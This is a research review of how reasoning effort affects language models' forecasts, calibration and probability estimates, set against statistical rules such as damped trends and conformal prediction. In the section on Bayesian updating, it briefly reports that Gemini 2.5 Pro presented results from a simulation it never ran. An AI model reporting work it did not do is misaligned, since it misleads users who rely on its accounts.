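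The main evidence that longer reasoning raises confidence comes from *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025). The paper tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). IPCC experts had labeled their confidence in each statement as low, medium, high or very high, and the model had to guess the labels with reasoning budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens. Its guesses were 6% too high on average without reasoning and 21.3% too high with a budget of 384 tokens. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum.

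The experiment tested only one model, and with 300 statements the small early gain could be luck. It also differed from the range experiments because the model guessed how confident experts were and never said how confident it was in its own guesses. Lacombe and colleagues also found that web search raised accuracy to almost 90%, but the IPCC publishes its labels next to the statements, so the model may have found the answers. When Hobor and colleagues let models search for statistics that nobody had published, the estimates got worse overall.

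*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes that a model may state higher confidence as its reasoning gets longer because the reasoning tends to become more consistent with itself, even if it is wrong. Similarly, Oskamp's psychologists grew more confident as they read more.

Kauk, by contrast, found that maximum effort raised the upper end of the models' 90% ranges by an average of 2.7 percentage points compared with medium effort, but did not significantly change the estimate itself. Nobody can check whether the wider ranges are better, because the outcome is unknown. But Hobor and colleagues also found wider ranges, so it is doubtful that longer reasoning generally makes models more confident.

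### Repairing ranges with conformal prediction

If a model's ranges are too narrow, past cases can show how much to widen them. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for doing this. The version that Hobor and colleagues used works as follows:

1. Collect the model's estimates and ranges for a set of cases with known outcomes.
2. Divide each error by the width of the model's range. If the model estimated 20% with a range of 15% to 25%, and the truth was 32%, the score is 12/10, or 1.2.
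3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up, where n is the number of cases. With 39 cases, this is the 38th score. Call it q, and suppose it is 1.8.
4. For a new case, multiply the width of the model's range by q, and extend the new range that far on each side of the estimate. An estimate of 40% with a range of 37% to 43% becomes 40 ± 10.8, or about 29% to 51%.

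The method works because, if the new case is like the 39 old ones, its still-unknown score is equally likely to take any of the 40 places when all the scores are ranked. The chance that it is no larger than the 38th smallest old score is therefore at least 38 in 40, or 95%. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or its errors don't follow a bell curve.

It does require the cases to be *exchangeable*, which means that their order carries no information. Parole data can violate this assumption, as when Illinois parolees of 1939 and 1940 did better than the 1938 table predicted. A growing series can also violate it, because the next value may be higher than any before it. If the developer replaces the model, the old scores no longer apply, and someone has to collect new ones.

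Hobor and colleagues used 30% of the answers for each model, effort level and dataset to calculate q, and tested the new ranges on the rest. Coverage came close to 95% in most cases. The typical q was between 2 and 5, which they describe as widening the ranges two to five times. But the new range extends q times the original width on each side of the estimate, so it is four to ten times as wide as the original. A range of 37% to 43% would become 28% to 52% if q were 2, and 10% to 70% if q were 5.

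The recommended minimum of 15 solved cases is too few for the 95% guarantee, because step 3 requires the 16th score and there are only 15. The guarantee needs at least 19 cases. With exactly 19, q is the largest score, so one bad miss determines the width of every range.

The guarantee also applies only to the average over all cases. Ranges could contain the truth 99% of the time for common illnesses and 80% for rare ones, and still average 95% overall. Because the method doesn't change the estimate itself, a biased model gets a wide range around a biased number. The same method works for a simple rule, using the rule's own past errors. Anyone with enough solved cases to correct a model's ranges can therefore also test a rule on those cases and see which of the two needs wider ranges.

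## Extending a growth trend past its end

The narrow ranges in those experiments were for fixed quantities, such as how common an illness is. When a quantity is growing, a forecaster also has to judge how long the growth will last, and someone who understands the growth well can make a bigger error than someone who doesn't.

Suppose a town records 50, 100, 200 and 400 cases of an illness in four successive weeks. Ana notices that cases double every week and predicts 6,400 cases four weeks from now. Ben notices only that cases rose by 200 last week, assumes the same rise each week, and predicts 1,200. If the doubling continues, Ana is right and Ben is 5,200 too low. But if the outbreak falls back to 100 cases by then, Ana is 6,300 too high and Ben only 1,100. Ana read the data better, but her forecast depends much more on the growth continuing.

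### Damped trends

A more cautious forecaster could assume that growth will fade. The damped trend method extends recent growth but shrinks it at each step into the future. As Gardner and McKenzie (2009), in *Why the damped trend works*, write it, the forecast for h weeks ahead is:

forecast = level + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × trend

The level is a smoothed estimate of the current value, and the trend is a smoothed estimate of the weekly change. The damping factor φ is between 0 and 1. The table shows several rules applied to the town's outbreak, with a level of 400, a trend of 200 and φ of 0.8.

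| Weeks ahead | No change | Damped trend | Straight line | Doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 560 | 600 | 800 |
| 4 | 400 | 872 | 1,200 | 6,400 |
| 20 | 400 | 1,191 | 4,400 | 419 million |

With this φ, the sum in brackets never reaches 4, so the damped forecast never reaches 1,200.

In practice, software picks the φ that best fits the past data. When Gardner and McKenzie fitted the method to 3,003 business, economic and other series, the best fit damped the trend in 84% or 70% of them, depending on how they set the starting values. For most of these series, a fading trend fit the past data better than a permanent one.

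### The Makridakis competitions

Those 3,003 series came from a competition run by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis. In 1979, he and a colleague published an article showing that simple forecasting methods did well against sophisticated ones. According to MOFC's *M1 competition*, a page from the center that runs the contests, statisticians replied that this was impossible. Makridakis responded by running competitions that tested many methods on the same data.

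Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) recall in *The M5 Accuracy competition* that relatively simple methods were about as accurate as sophisticated ones in the first three M competitions. Green and Armstrong (2015) calculate in *Simple versus complex forecasting* that the simple methods' errors were 34% smaller than those of the complex methods in the first competition, 27% smaller in the second and about 1% smaller in the third. They suspect the gap closed because contestants had learned how hard simple methods were to beat and had started using them.

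Green and Armstrong also collected 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods from 32 papers. The simple methods were about as accurate or more accurate in 81 of them, and in the 25 papers that gave figures, the complex methods' errors were 27% larger on average. Green and Armstrong call their own assessments crude. They decided which methods counted as simple, judging by whether the people using a forecast could understand how it was made rather than by the number of variables.

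Complex methods have won since then. The fourth competition had 100,000 series, and the winning entry combined a standard smoothing formula with a neural network, as described in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks* (Smyl, 2020). Its error was nearly 10% lower than the benchmark's, according to *The M4 Competition*. But 12 of the 17 most accurate entries combined mostly statistical methods, and INSEAD Knowledge reports that pure machine learning did worse than standard statistics.

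In the fifth competition, teams forecast 42,840 series of Walmart sales. *Forecasting with trees* (2021) describes how machine learning methods based on decision trees took the top ranks. Notes published as *M5 Competition Virtual Awards Ceremony* (2020) report that the winner beat the best statistical benchmark, a simple smoothing formula, by 22.4%, though gains were small or negative at the extremes of the forecast ranges. Only 7.5% of the teams beat that benchmark.

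The Walmart contest suited complex methods. Teams had more than five years of daily sales for thousands of related products, along with prices and promotions, and had to forecast only 28 days ahead. In contrast, a language model given 60 numbers and asked to forecast the next 210 has far less data and must predict more than three times as many values as it was given.

### Scoring a whole forecast

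In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested how language models forecast quantities that grow and then stop growing. For each question, a model gave the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of its forecast. A 90th percentile of 2,000 means the model assigned a 90% chance to an outcome below 2,000.

Pinball loss grades one percentile at a time. If q is the forecast, y is the outcome and τ is the percentile as a fraction (0.9 for the 90th), the loss is:

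- τ × (y − q) if the outcome is above the forecast
- (1 − τ) × (q − y) if the outcome is below it

| Forecast for the 90th percentile | Loss if the outcome is 50 | Loss if the outcome is 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 195 | 50 |
| 400 | 35 | 990 |

Outcomes should land above the 90th percentile only one time in ten, so each unit of error in that direction is penalized nine times as heavily as a unit in the other. A high 90th percentile is therefore not a mistake in itself. If 50 and 1,500 are the only possible outcomes, 2,000 is the better of these two forecasts whenever the chance of 1,500 is above about 15%.

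The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades the whole forecast:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome y is no higher than z, and 1[z ≥ y] is 1 if the outcome is no higher than z and 0 otherwise. The squared difference between them is the Brier score for the threshold z, and the integral adds up these scores over every threshold. CRPS also equals twice the average pinball loss over all percentiles. Lower scores are better, and CRPS has no upper limit.

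A Brier score for a single yes-or-no question has an upper limit, so it can hide a wild forecast. Suppose two forecasters both give an 80% chance of 50 cases. One assigns the remaining 20% to 500 cases and the other assigns it to 100,000. The outcome is 50. Both gave a 20% chance of more than 300 cases, so both get a Brier score of 0.04 on that question, but their CRPS values are 18 and 3,998. The two forecasts are equally useful for deciding whether to open one extra ward at 300 cases, but not for deciding how many doses to order.

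### Simulated worlds

Merrill and colleagues ranked 29 models by general capability, using an index that combines scores on many standard tests, and calculated how closely this ranking matched the ranking by forecast quality. A positive correlation means that more capable models tended to forecast better. These correlations don't measure the effect of longer reasoning, because the study compares different models and most of them ran at their lowest reasoning setting in every experiment except the simulated worlds.

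The simulated worlds come from Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer players build rival civilizations. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), the software freezes a game at turn 60 and produces a report of about 300 lines on each civilization's treasury, cities, territory and so on. A model reads the report and forecasts these quantities 30 to 210 turns later. The game then continues, so the answers can't be in any training data.

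At 30 turns, capability and forecast quality correlated at +0.67. At 210 turns, the correlation was −0.42 (95% confidence interval −0.72 to −0.02). It was negative for the four quantities that often fall (treasury, territory, population and number of cities) and positive for the number of technologies, which can't fall, and for the overall score. Of these six, only treasury had a statistically significant result on its own. The questions covered only 11 games, so a few unusual games could have strongly influenced the results.

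Most of the reversal came from the 90th percentile. More capable models set it higher, in line with the growth so far, while their 10th percentile showed no such pattern. When Merrill and colleagues converted the same forecasts into yes-or-no answers, more capable models scored better again, with a correlation of +0.50. On the four quantities that often fall, the correlation using CRPS was −0.51.

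### Synthetic epidemics

To find out what caused the reversal, the researchers generated 50 artificial epidemics. In their model, new infections each day equal β × S × I / N, where S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, I is the number infected, N is the population and β is how easily the disease spreads. Infections grow exponentially while almost everyone can still catch the disease. On a random day between 70 and 149, a public health measure cut β by 30% to 70%. The language models received the first 60 days as a plain list of numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. More capable models did worse, with a correlation of −0.62.

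As a control, the researchers used series that grew in a straight line and then dropped. More capable models did better on these, with a correlation of +0.61. An appendix describes the same control as showing no correlation, so the size of this figure is doubtful, but neither version shows more capable models doing worse. A sudden drop alone therefore did not cause the problem, which seems to need steep growth as well.

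But every one of these epidemics ended, which favored any forecaster who predicted that growth would stop. Merrill and colleagues didn't test exponential growth that continues, and Ana's forecast would be the most accurate in that case.

They also compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, each before and after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Greater size and post-training both made the long-range epidemic forecasts worse. For the larger model, post-training made the CRPS at least ten times worse in 63% of the epidemics. Even without the most extreme cases, its average error was about 36 quadrillion infections a day, in populations of at most a million. These models only continued the list of numbers and wrote no reasoning, so this kind of error can occur without a chain of thought.

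### Measles, influenza and prices

The researchers then used real data, again as unlabeled numbers.

| Data | How far ahead | Correlation between capability and quality |
|---|---|---|
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 |
| COVID-19 in 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities from 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 |
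| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |
| Recent US influenza | All horizons together | +0.14 |
| US influenza epidemics, 1919–1951 | All horizons together | +0.22 |

The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because they already knew that the trend had broken. These results show that the reversal can happen, but not how often forecasters would encounter it. The measles data are better evidence because the researchers used all 1,339 state seasons with good enough records, whether mild or severe. Even so, every measles season ends, so any growth in cases was bound to stop. The measles result also depends somewhat on which models the researchers included. Without the three Mistral models, the 16-week correlation shrank from −0.40 to −0.20, which is weak enough to be due to chance.

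Neither influenza result differs significantly from zero. Merrill and colleagues had predicted a reversal only where growth is steep, and even in the fastest-growing influenza epidemics the typical overshoot was only threefold. The null results fit their explanation, but with seven models, the historical test could easily have missed a real effect.

Their account of the measles errors is less convincing. They say that more capable models lost points in routine seasons, when cases stayed far below those models' raised 90th percentile. But on average, only 21% of outcomes at 16 weeks were below the models' 90th percentile, when 90% should have been. The models usually forecast too few cases, and more capable models did so less often. A few enormous overestimates probably outweighed this advantage. Three models had an average CRPS above 100,000, compared with about 400 for the Mistral models.

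This would also explain why the problem didn't show up in yes-or-no scores. On the measles data, the researchers tried nine thresholds, and more capable models did better at every one, even the highest, which only a tenth of outcomes exceeded. They recommend either CRPS or Brier scores at several high thresholds, but these results suggest that the thresholds would have to be higher than almost all the outcomes.

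### Telling the model what the numbers are

A person who knows that the numbers are measles cases also knows that the season will end. Giving the models this kind of information had uneven effects:

- For COVID-19, naming the country and start date moved the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39.
- For house prices, naming the index and city raised it by 0.86, to above zero.
- For measles and the artificial epidemics, it rose by 0.36 and 0.24 but stayed negative.
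- For hyperinflation, it didn't change.

The COVID-19 predictions may have improved partly because a model given the country and date can draw on training data about how the pandemic went there, which it couldn't do for a new disease. A general warning that the trend "may or may not continue" helped only with house prices.

The hyperinflation result is the strangest because the models could describe the history. When the researchers asked four of them what was happening in each country at the time, 46 of the 48 answers correctly described the crisis. In one forecast for Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilize prices, continued "But following the trend...", and gave a median about seven million times too high. As with the paragraphs about sleep and stress in the grade predictions, mentioning a factor didn't ensure that the model weighted it sensibly.

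### Reasoning, and a missing baseline

In the simulated worlds, the models ran at their default settings, and 11 of the 28 in the analysis reasoned before answering. Among these 11, the correlation at 210 turns was −0.56, a stronger reversal than the −0.42 for all 28, though with so few models that correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The correlation was −0.79 among the six models that could reason but had it switched off, so the stronger reversal in the reasoning group is not good evidence that reasoning makes the problem worse.

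In a more direct test, Merrill and colleagues had three of the most capable models forecast 300 measles series again with extended reasoning. They told the models that the numbers were measles cases.

| Model | Change in CRPS, 16 weeks ahead | Change in CRPS, 20 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +3.7 | −2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −5.1 | −5.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | −22.4 | +5.2 |

The 16-week scores were between 520 and 628, so these changes are small, and most are improvements. At 8 and 12 weeks, reasoning improved GPT-5.1's score by about 44 points. This comparison is the only part of the study that changes the reasoning and keeps the model the same, and it provides no evidence that longer reasoning makes models extend growth too far.

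Neither paper compares the models with a simple statistical rule, such as predicting no change or a damped trend. The only baseline, which spreads probability evenly over the possible answers, is in a pilot by Lee and colleagues in which ten people answered 24 questions about two simulated worlds. The baseline scored 0.152 on a rescaled CRPS, and the participants' averaged forecasts scored 0.154.

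For the yes-or-no questions, though, always answering "50%" gives a Brier score of 0.25, which can serve as a baseline. The nine models that Lee and colleagues examined most closely averaged 0.205 at 30 turns and 0.264 at 210 turns, so at the longest horizon they would have done better on average by answering "50%" to every question.

A damped trend would have avoided the worst overshoots in the epidemics and hyperinflations because its forecasts level off. It might still have done badly on measles, where most outcomes were higher than the models predicted and its forecasts could have been even lower.

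## When more reasoning improves predictions

Extended reasoning made little difference to the measles forecasts, but it makes models far more accurate at some other tasks. The best evidence comes from comparing the same model at higher and lower reasoning effort.

### Mathematics and logic

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between direct answers and chains of thought from 110 papers. The chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbol manipulation, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8, although a common view in 2024 was that a chain of thought would help with nearly any problem that takes reasoning.

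The researchers then ran 14 models on 20 sets of questions and got similar results. On MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, up to 95% of the improvement came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response.

Another of their experiments suggests why. Models wrote math problems as short computer programs. Then the model stated the program's result at once, the model worked through the program step by step, or a computer ran it. Working through the steps was usually much more accurate than stating the result at once, and running the program was usually better still. A chain of thought therefore helps mainly with carrying out steps the model has already planned, which ordinary software can often do more reliably.

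The models in this study reasoned only because they were prompted to. Developers now train models to reason, so reasoning may now help with other kinds of problems too.

### Predicting machine-learning experiments

AI researchers have more ideas than time to test them, so they would benefit from knowing in advance which ones will work. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can predict this. Three models proposed and made changes to programs written for eight old Kaggle competitions, which are public contests to build the most accurate predictor. One change added a second predictor and averaged its output with the first one's, which cut the program's error from 0.432 to 0.361.

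Five models then read each program, its score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score. The analysis covered 269 ideas. R² in the table is the square of the correlation between predicted and actual changes in score.

| Model | R², lowest effort | R², highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| GLM-5.3 | about the same | 0.18 |
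| Kimi K3 | about the same | 0.13 |

The 95% intervals around these figures overlap, but the gain could still be real because the same ideas were easy or hard to predict at both settings. The gain itself, when measured directly, was clearly above zero for GPT-6 Astra and nearly so for Claude Opus 5.5.

An improvement of this size would help someone choosing among many ideas. If predictions and outcomes follow bell curves, the idea a model ranks first achieves, on average, √R² times the gain of the best idea. For Claude Opus 5.5, that share rises from 59% to 70%.

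R² doesn't measure whether the predicted changes are the right size. Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes, because even Claude Opus 5.5 predicted only about 0.61 standard deviations of change for each standard deviation that occurred. But any forecaster with incomplete information would be expected to underestimate them, since nobody can foresee the luck behind some of the largest changes. A fairer check is how much change occurred for each standard deviation that the model predicted. For Claude Opus 5.5, this was about 0.80 (R² divided by 0.61), so its predictions were, if anything, slightly too large.

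The study compared the models with chance but not with a statistical rule, such as one that predicts the average result of similar past changes. The researchers also ran each idea only once, on small problems. Because the competitions are old and public, longer reasoning may have helped partly by letting the models recall solutions they had seen in training.

### Errors of belief and errors of decision

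People often want a prediction to help them make a decision, and reasoning may help more with one than the other. Suppose that treating a healthy patient does 3 units of harm and failing to treat a sick one does 7. If a patient's risk of being sick is 40%, treating does 0.6 × 3, or 1.8, units of harm on average, and not treating does 0.4 × 7, or 2.8. A model that advises against treatment adds 1.0 unit of harm on average. It may have made an error of belief, by estimating the risk at 20%, or an error of decision, by estimating 40% correctly and then choosing the wrong action.

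In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the two errors separately. They gave models a table of past cases with yes-or-no features and known outcomes. The models estimated the probability of the outcome for a new case and, in a separate conversation, made a decision under each of nine sets of costs. The results table covers tests with five features and 300 past cases. Losses are percentages of the largest possible loss. The lower setting is no reasoning or, for the Gemini model, minimal reasoning.

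| Model | Loss from beliefs, less → more reasoning | Loss from decisions, less → more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.5 → 1.7 | 1.9 → 0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.4 → 2.9 | 4.3 → 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.1 → 2.2 | 3.4 → 0.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.4 → 2.1 | 0.4 → 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6 → 1.6 | 0.4 → 0.7 |

Reasoning nearly eliminated decision errors in the five models that made many of them. This fits the findings on mathematics, because choosing the action with the lower expected loss is arithmetic once the probability is known. But reasoning improved the beliefs of only one of the five models, and it doubled the loss from beliefs for two.

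The way Sun and colleagues built the data may explain the doubling. The true probability depended only on how many features were present, so a unit-weighted rule was ideal. Fifty of the 300 past cases had exactly two features present, but only about five had any given pair. Someone who counted features could have read the exact probability from the 50 cases, while someone who looked only for identical cases would have had about five to use.

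The researchers also scored the models against the rate among identical cases. By that standard, reasoning *reduced* the loss from beliefs, from 3.4 to 1.1 for GPT-5.4 Mini and from 2.6 to 0.3 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Reasoning seems to have led these models to match identical cases more precisely, when a simple count of features would have predicted better. Burgess avoided this problem by adding up his 21 factors. But the models had to infer from the data that only the number of features mattered, because the instructions didn't say so.

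### Updating on new evidence

Reasoning improves a model's probability estimates much more when the model has all the necessary numbers. Suppose a protein has a 25% chance of being type A and a 75% chance of being type B, and a test result is four times as likely for type A as for type B. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of 1 to 3 by 4, which gives 4 to 3, or a 57% chance of type A.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models longer problems of this kind, with eight types of protein and six possible experiments. They invented the proteins so that the models couldn't know the answers from training. Without reasoning, all five open-weight models drifted far from the correct probabilities. By the end, they gave the true type a probability more than 30 percentage points lower, on average, than an ideal calculator that chose its own experiments did. Three of the five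 models could also run with reasoning, which made their probabilities almost exact.

A harder version had no exact formula and required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly but reported results from a simulation it had never run. When the researchers let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct probabilities.

The models also played Twenty Questions, guessing an animal from yes-or-no answers. Reasoning made their beliefs much more consistent with their own earlier judgments. However, the researchers had no outside standard to check those judgments against, so consistent beliefs could still be wrong.

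### Easy questions and recovery from mistakes

If long reasoning were harmful in general, it should cause mistakes on easy questions. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *OptimalThinkingBench* with questions such as how many centimeters long a one-meter steel rod is. They also used hard puzzles and competition mathematics. For models that can answer with reasoning off or on, the table shows the percentage of correct answers in each mode.

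| Model | Easy questions, off → on | Hard questions, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0 → 93.8 | 6.9 → 29.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9 → 98.1 | 14.0 → 47.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 96.9 → 98.3 | 18.9 → 55.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4 → 99.3 | 32.1 → 58.3 |

Aggarwal and colleagues found little evidence that reasoning significantly harmed the Qwen3 models on easy questions, though it often used hundreds of tokens for no benefit. But they kept an easy general-knowledge question only if another model got it right eight times in a row. They also chose the puzzles because a small model with reasoning beat a large one without it, so part of the gain on hard questions came from how they selected the puzzles.

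These results also provide little evidence about predictions from weak cues, because converting meters to centimeters doesn't involve cues like sleep or stress that a model could weight too heavily.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared small open-weight models trained to reason at length with similar models that were not. The reasoning models scored higher on four of six tests, sometimes because they recovered from mistakes. On one mathematics test, they reached the right answer in 40.8% of the responses that contained a flaw, compared with 17.8% for the other models. But they scored lower on LogiQA2, a test of logical arguments (54.1% versus 58.4%), partly because the other models took shortcuts that worked. The two groups were separate models with different training, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning.

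Mistakes may also be harder to correct in prediction than in mathematics. A model can catch a wrong sum by checking it, but rereading a prisoner's file won't show whether it gave a welding course too much weight.

### Answers that a model can work out

The evidence is strongest that more reasoning helps when the model can work out the answer from what it has been given. This was possible for the mathematics problems, the decisions with stated costs and the simple protein problems, but not for the population statistics that Hobor and colleagues asked about, where higher effort had no consistent effect on accuracy.

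Longer reasoning doesn't always help, however, even when the answer can be worked out. A reader can work out what one character in a story thinks another believes by keeping track of who saw what. Yet *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that long reasoning made models worse at the most complex questions about people's beliefs, while higher reasoning effort made no significant difference on simpler ones. Long reasoning also lowered accuracy when Gema and colleagues added irrelevant statements to a trivial counting problem.

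Reasoning can also help when nobody can work out an exact answer. Nobody can calculate the result of a machine-learning experiment without running it, but a model may be able to work out part of the result from the code. The three models that gained from more reasoning in that study also did worse when the researchers withheld the code changes. This fits the idea that the models were reasoning from the code, but most of those differences were within the margin of error.

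Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, found a benefit from higher reasoning effort in forecasting real events. They ran GPT-5.4 at three effort levels on 90 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. When the model searched the web and then wrote a forecast, it did markedly worse at low effort. But the number of searches also varied with effort, so the model may have had less information as well as less reasoning. Forecasts worsened much less at low effort in a version that first calculated a starting probability with a statistical model. Perhaps this calculation replaced some of the reasoning the model would otherwise have had to do, though the experiment didn't test this.

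### Solved examples

In the grades experiment, longer reasoning no longer made most models' predictions worse once the models had seen some other students' actual grades. This shows that examples can prevent the harm, but not that they make longer reasoning helpful.

Giving models examples doesn't always prevent reasoning from making their predictions worse. In the grammar experiment, reasoning made most models less accurate even though they could see correct strings. Sun and colleagues supplied 300 solved cases, and most models' beliefs did not improve. Sprague and colleagues found that putting worked examples in the prompt had little effect on which tasks benefited from a chain of thought, but those examples demonstrated a method rather than providing data about similar cases.

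Training on solved cases doesn't necessarily make reasoning useful. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained small models to predict which of two research ideas would score higher on a benchmark. Those that learned from about 10,600 solved pairs to answer directly were right 77.1% of the time, compared with 71.35% for the best version that reasoned first. The two versions were also trained differently, so reasoning may not have caused the gap.

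Examples may help a reasoning model when they reveal a strong cue that is easy to name, which would reconcile these results. Study hours are such a cue, unlike the patterns in an artificial grammar. Researchers could test this by repeating the grades experiment with the same examples but a weaker link between study hours and grades.

### Stronger models

The machine-learning study suggests that reasoning helps only models that are already good at a task. Mule and colleagues' comparison of research ideas shows a similar pattern. GPT-5 improved as its reasoning budget grew, though by less with each increase, while the much weaker Llama 3.1 fell from 30.0% to 27.4% when a prompt told it to reason. A model that knows little about a subject may have nothing useful to add when it reasons for longer.

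Weaker models often gain the most from reasoning. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, reasoning cut GPT-5.4 Mini's total loss from 5.7% to 2.9%, while the larger GPT-5.5 went from 3.4% to 2.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not improve. The small Qwen3-1.7B quadrupled its score on hard puzzles. Claude Opus 4, one of the strongest models of its time, was among those whose grade predictions got worse with more reasoning.

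The idea that reasoning helps stronger models more is therefore only a conjecture. It may hold for tasks that depend on expert knowledge but not for those that mostly need careful arithmetic. The machine-learning study can't settle this, because the models that improved differ from those that didn't in more than overall ability. The three that improved come from two American companies, while the other two are Chinese open-weight models, and the two groups also differ in their training and in what each effort setting does.

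## Reasoning models and statistical rules tested on the same cases

Even when extra reasoning helps a model, a formula may still predict better, so researchers have also tested the two on the same cases.

### GPT-5 and the parole hearings

In a parole experiment, Laqueur and Copus had seven language models read 113 hearing transcripts. GPT-5, one of the seven, beat a statistical model.

With a sample of only 113 people, chance can affect a predictor's score considerably. Suppose 30 of the 113 were rearrested and a predictor's AUC was 0.70. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.58, not much better than guessing, to about 0.82. Comparing two predictors on the same people is somewhat more precise, because a hard case tends to be hard for both, but a lead of a few points would still be uncertain.

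Testing seven language models also made it more likely that one would come out ahead by luck. If all seven were equally good and made independent errors, the top scorer would land about 0.08 above its true AUC in this example. The advantage would be smaller if the models tended to make the same mistakes. Testing on a new set of hearings would show how much of GPT-5's lead was real.

Statistical models can be a demanding baseline for reasoning models in parole prediction. In an earlier study of parole in New York, Laqueur and Copus used machine learning to estimate that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the overall or violent felony arrest rate. But any comparison of the two kinds of model on parole cases can score predictions only for people who were released.

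### How much of a lead comes from extra information

GPT-5 had transcripts that the statistical model lacked. *Predicting Postpartum Hemorrhage Using Clinical Features Extracted With Large Language Models* shows how researchers can separate the value of extra information from the skill of weighing it. In this study of heavy bleeding after childbirth, a language model predicted the bleeding directly and also extracted cues from patients' records for a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the cues into a probability. The table gives the results for bleeding that led doctors to intervene.

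| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on structured data only | 0.71 |
| Logistic regression on cues the language model extracted | 0.79 |
| Language model predicting directly | 0.84 |

The language model scored about 0.14 higher than the ordinary regression, and better cues account for more than 60% of that difference. The rest may come from weighing the cues better, or from details that the extraction left out. On the test set, the direct predictions scored 0.79 to 0.80, and the formulas with extracted cues scored 0.76 to 0.78. Unlike Meehl's case readers, this language model could both identify useful cues and combine them well.

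If a formula using cues from the parole transcripts were about as accurate as GPT-5, the parole board could make predictions with weights that anyone can inspect.

### Patient records

*ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with statistical models on hospital data. GPT-5 ran at high reasoning effort. The table shows AUCs for the structured records, which contain measurements such as blood pressure but no notes.

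| Predictor | Death in hospital | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no training on these records | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Best statistical model, full training data | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Best statistical model, 10 training cases | 0.80 | – |

GPT-4o, an older model without a reasoning mode, scored 0.86 for predicting deaths when the prompt included examples. It beat every statistical model trained on only ten cases, but not those trained on the full data from 8,750 patients. Only 17 of the 200 test patients died, so all the figures for deaths are rough. The models also saw data from the entire hospital stay, which makes the task less like forecasting.

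Language models did better with written notes. DeepSeek-R1 predicted deaths with an AUC of 0.91 from notes made in the first 24 hours after admission, compared with 0.88 for the best specialized text model. That gap could easily be due to chance, because only 20 of these 200 patients died.

More information sometimes made GPT-5 worse. Its AUC for deaths was 0.98 when it read only the discharge summaries and 0.92 when it also had the structured records. Doctors write these summaries after the outcome, so the 0.98 is not a forecast. But the drop is similar to what happened with the irrelevant statements in the fruit-counting task.

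*Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues, 2026) compares survival estimates from GPT-5.6-Sol, a reasoning model, with those from random survival forests, which average many decision trees. Both used the same facts about cancer patients, which the language model received as a short description. The researchers trained a separate forest for each of five cancers at each of two institutions. For prostate cancer at one institution, the language model's estimates were off by 5.5 years on average and the forest's by 6.6. For lung cancer there, the forest was slightly more accurate, with an average error of 2.2 years compared with the language model's 2.4.

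The forest ranked patients by risk more accurately than GPT-5.6-Sol for every cancer at both institutions. In the prostate group, it ordered 82% of patient pairs correctly, compared with 75% for GPT-5.6-Sol. GPT-5.6-Sol's estimates of how long people with a given cancer live seem roughly right, but it is worse at predicting which of two patients will die sooner. It is therefore more useful to a patient who wants a rough prognosis than to a hospital deciding whom to treat first.

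Brown, Yan and colleagues also found that locally trained models did better than large language models on health records, in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*. However, most of these statistical models are far more complex than a sum on a worksheet, so their results don't show that a simple rule would also have done better.

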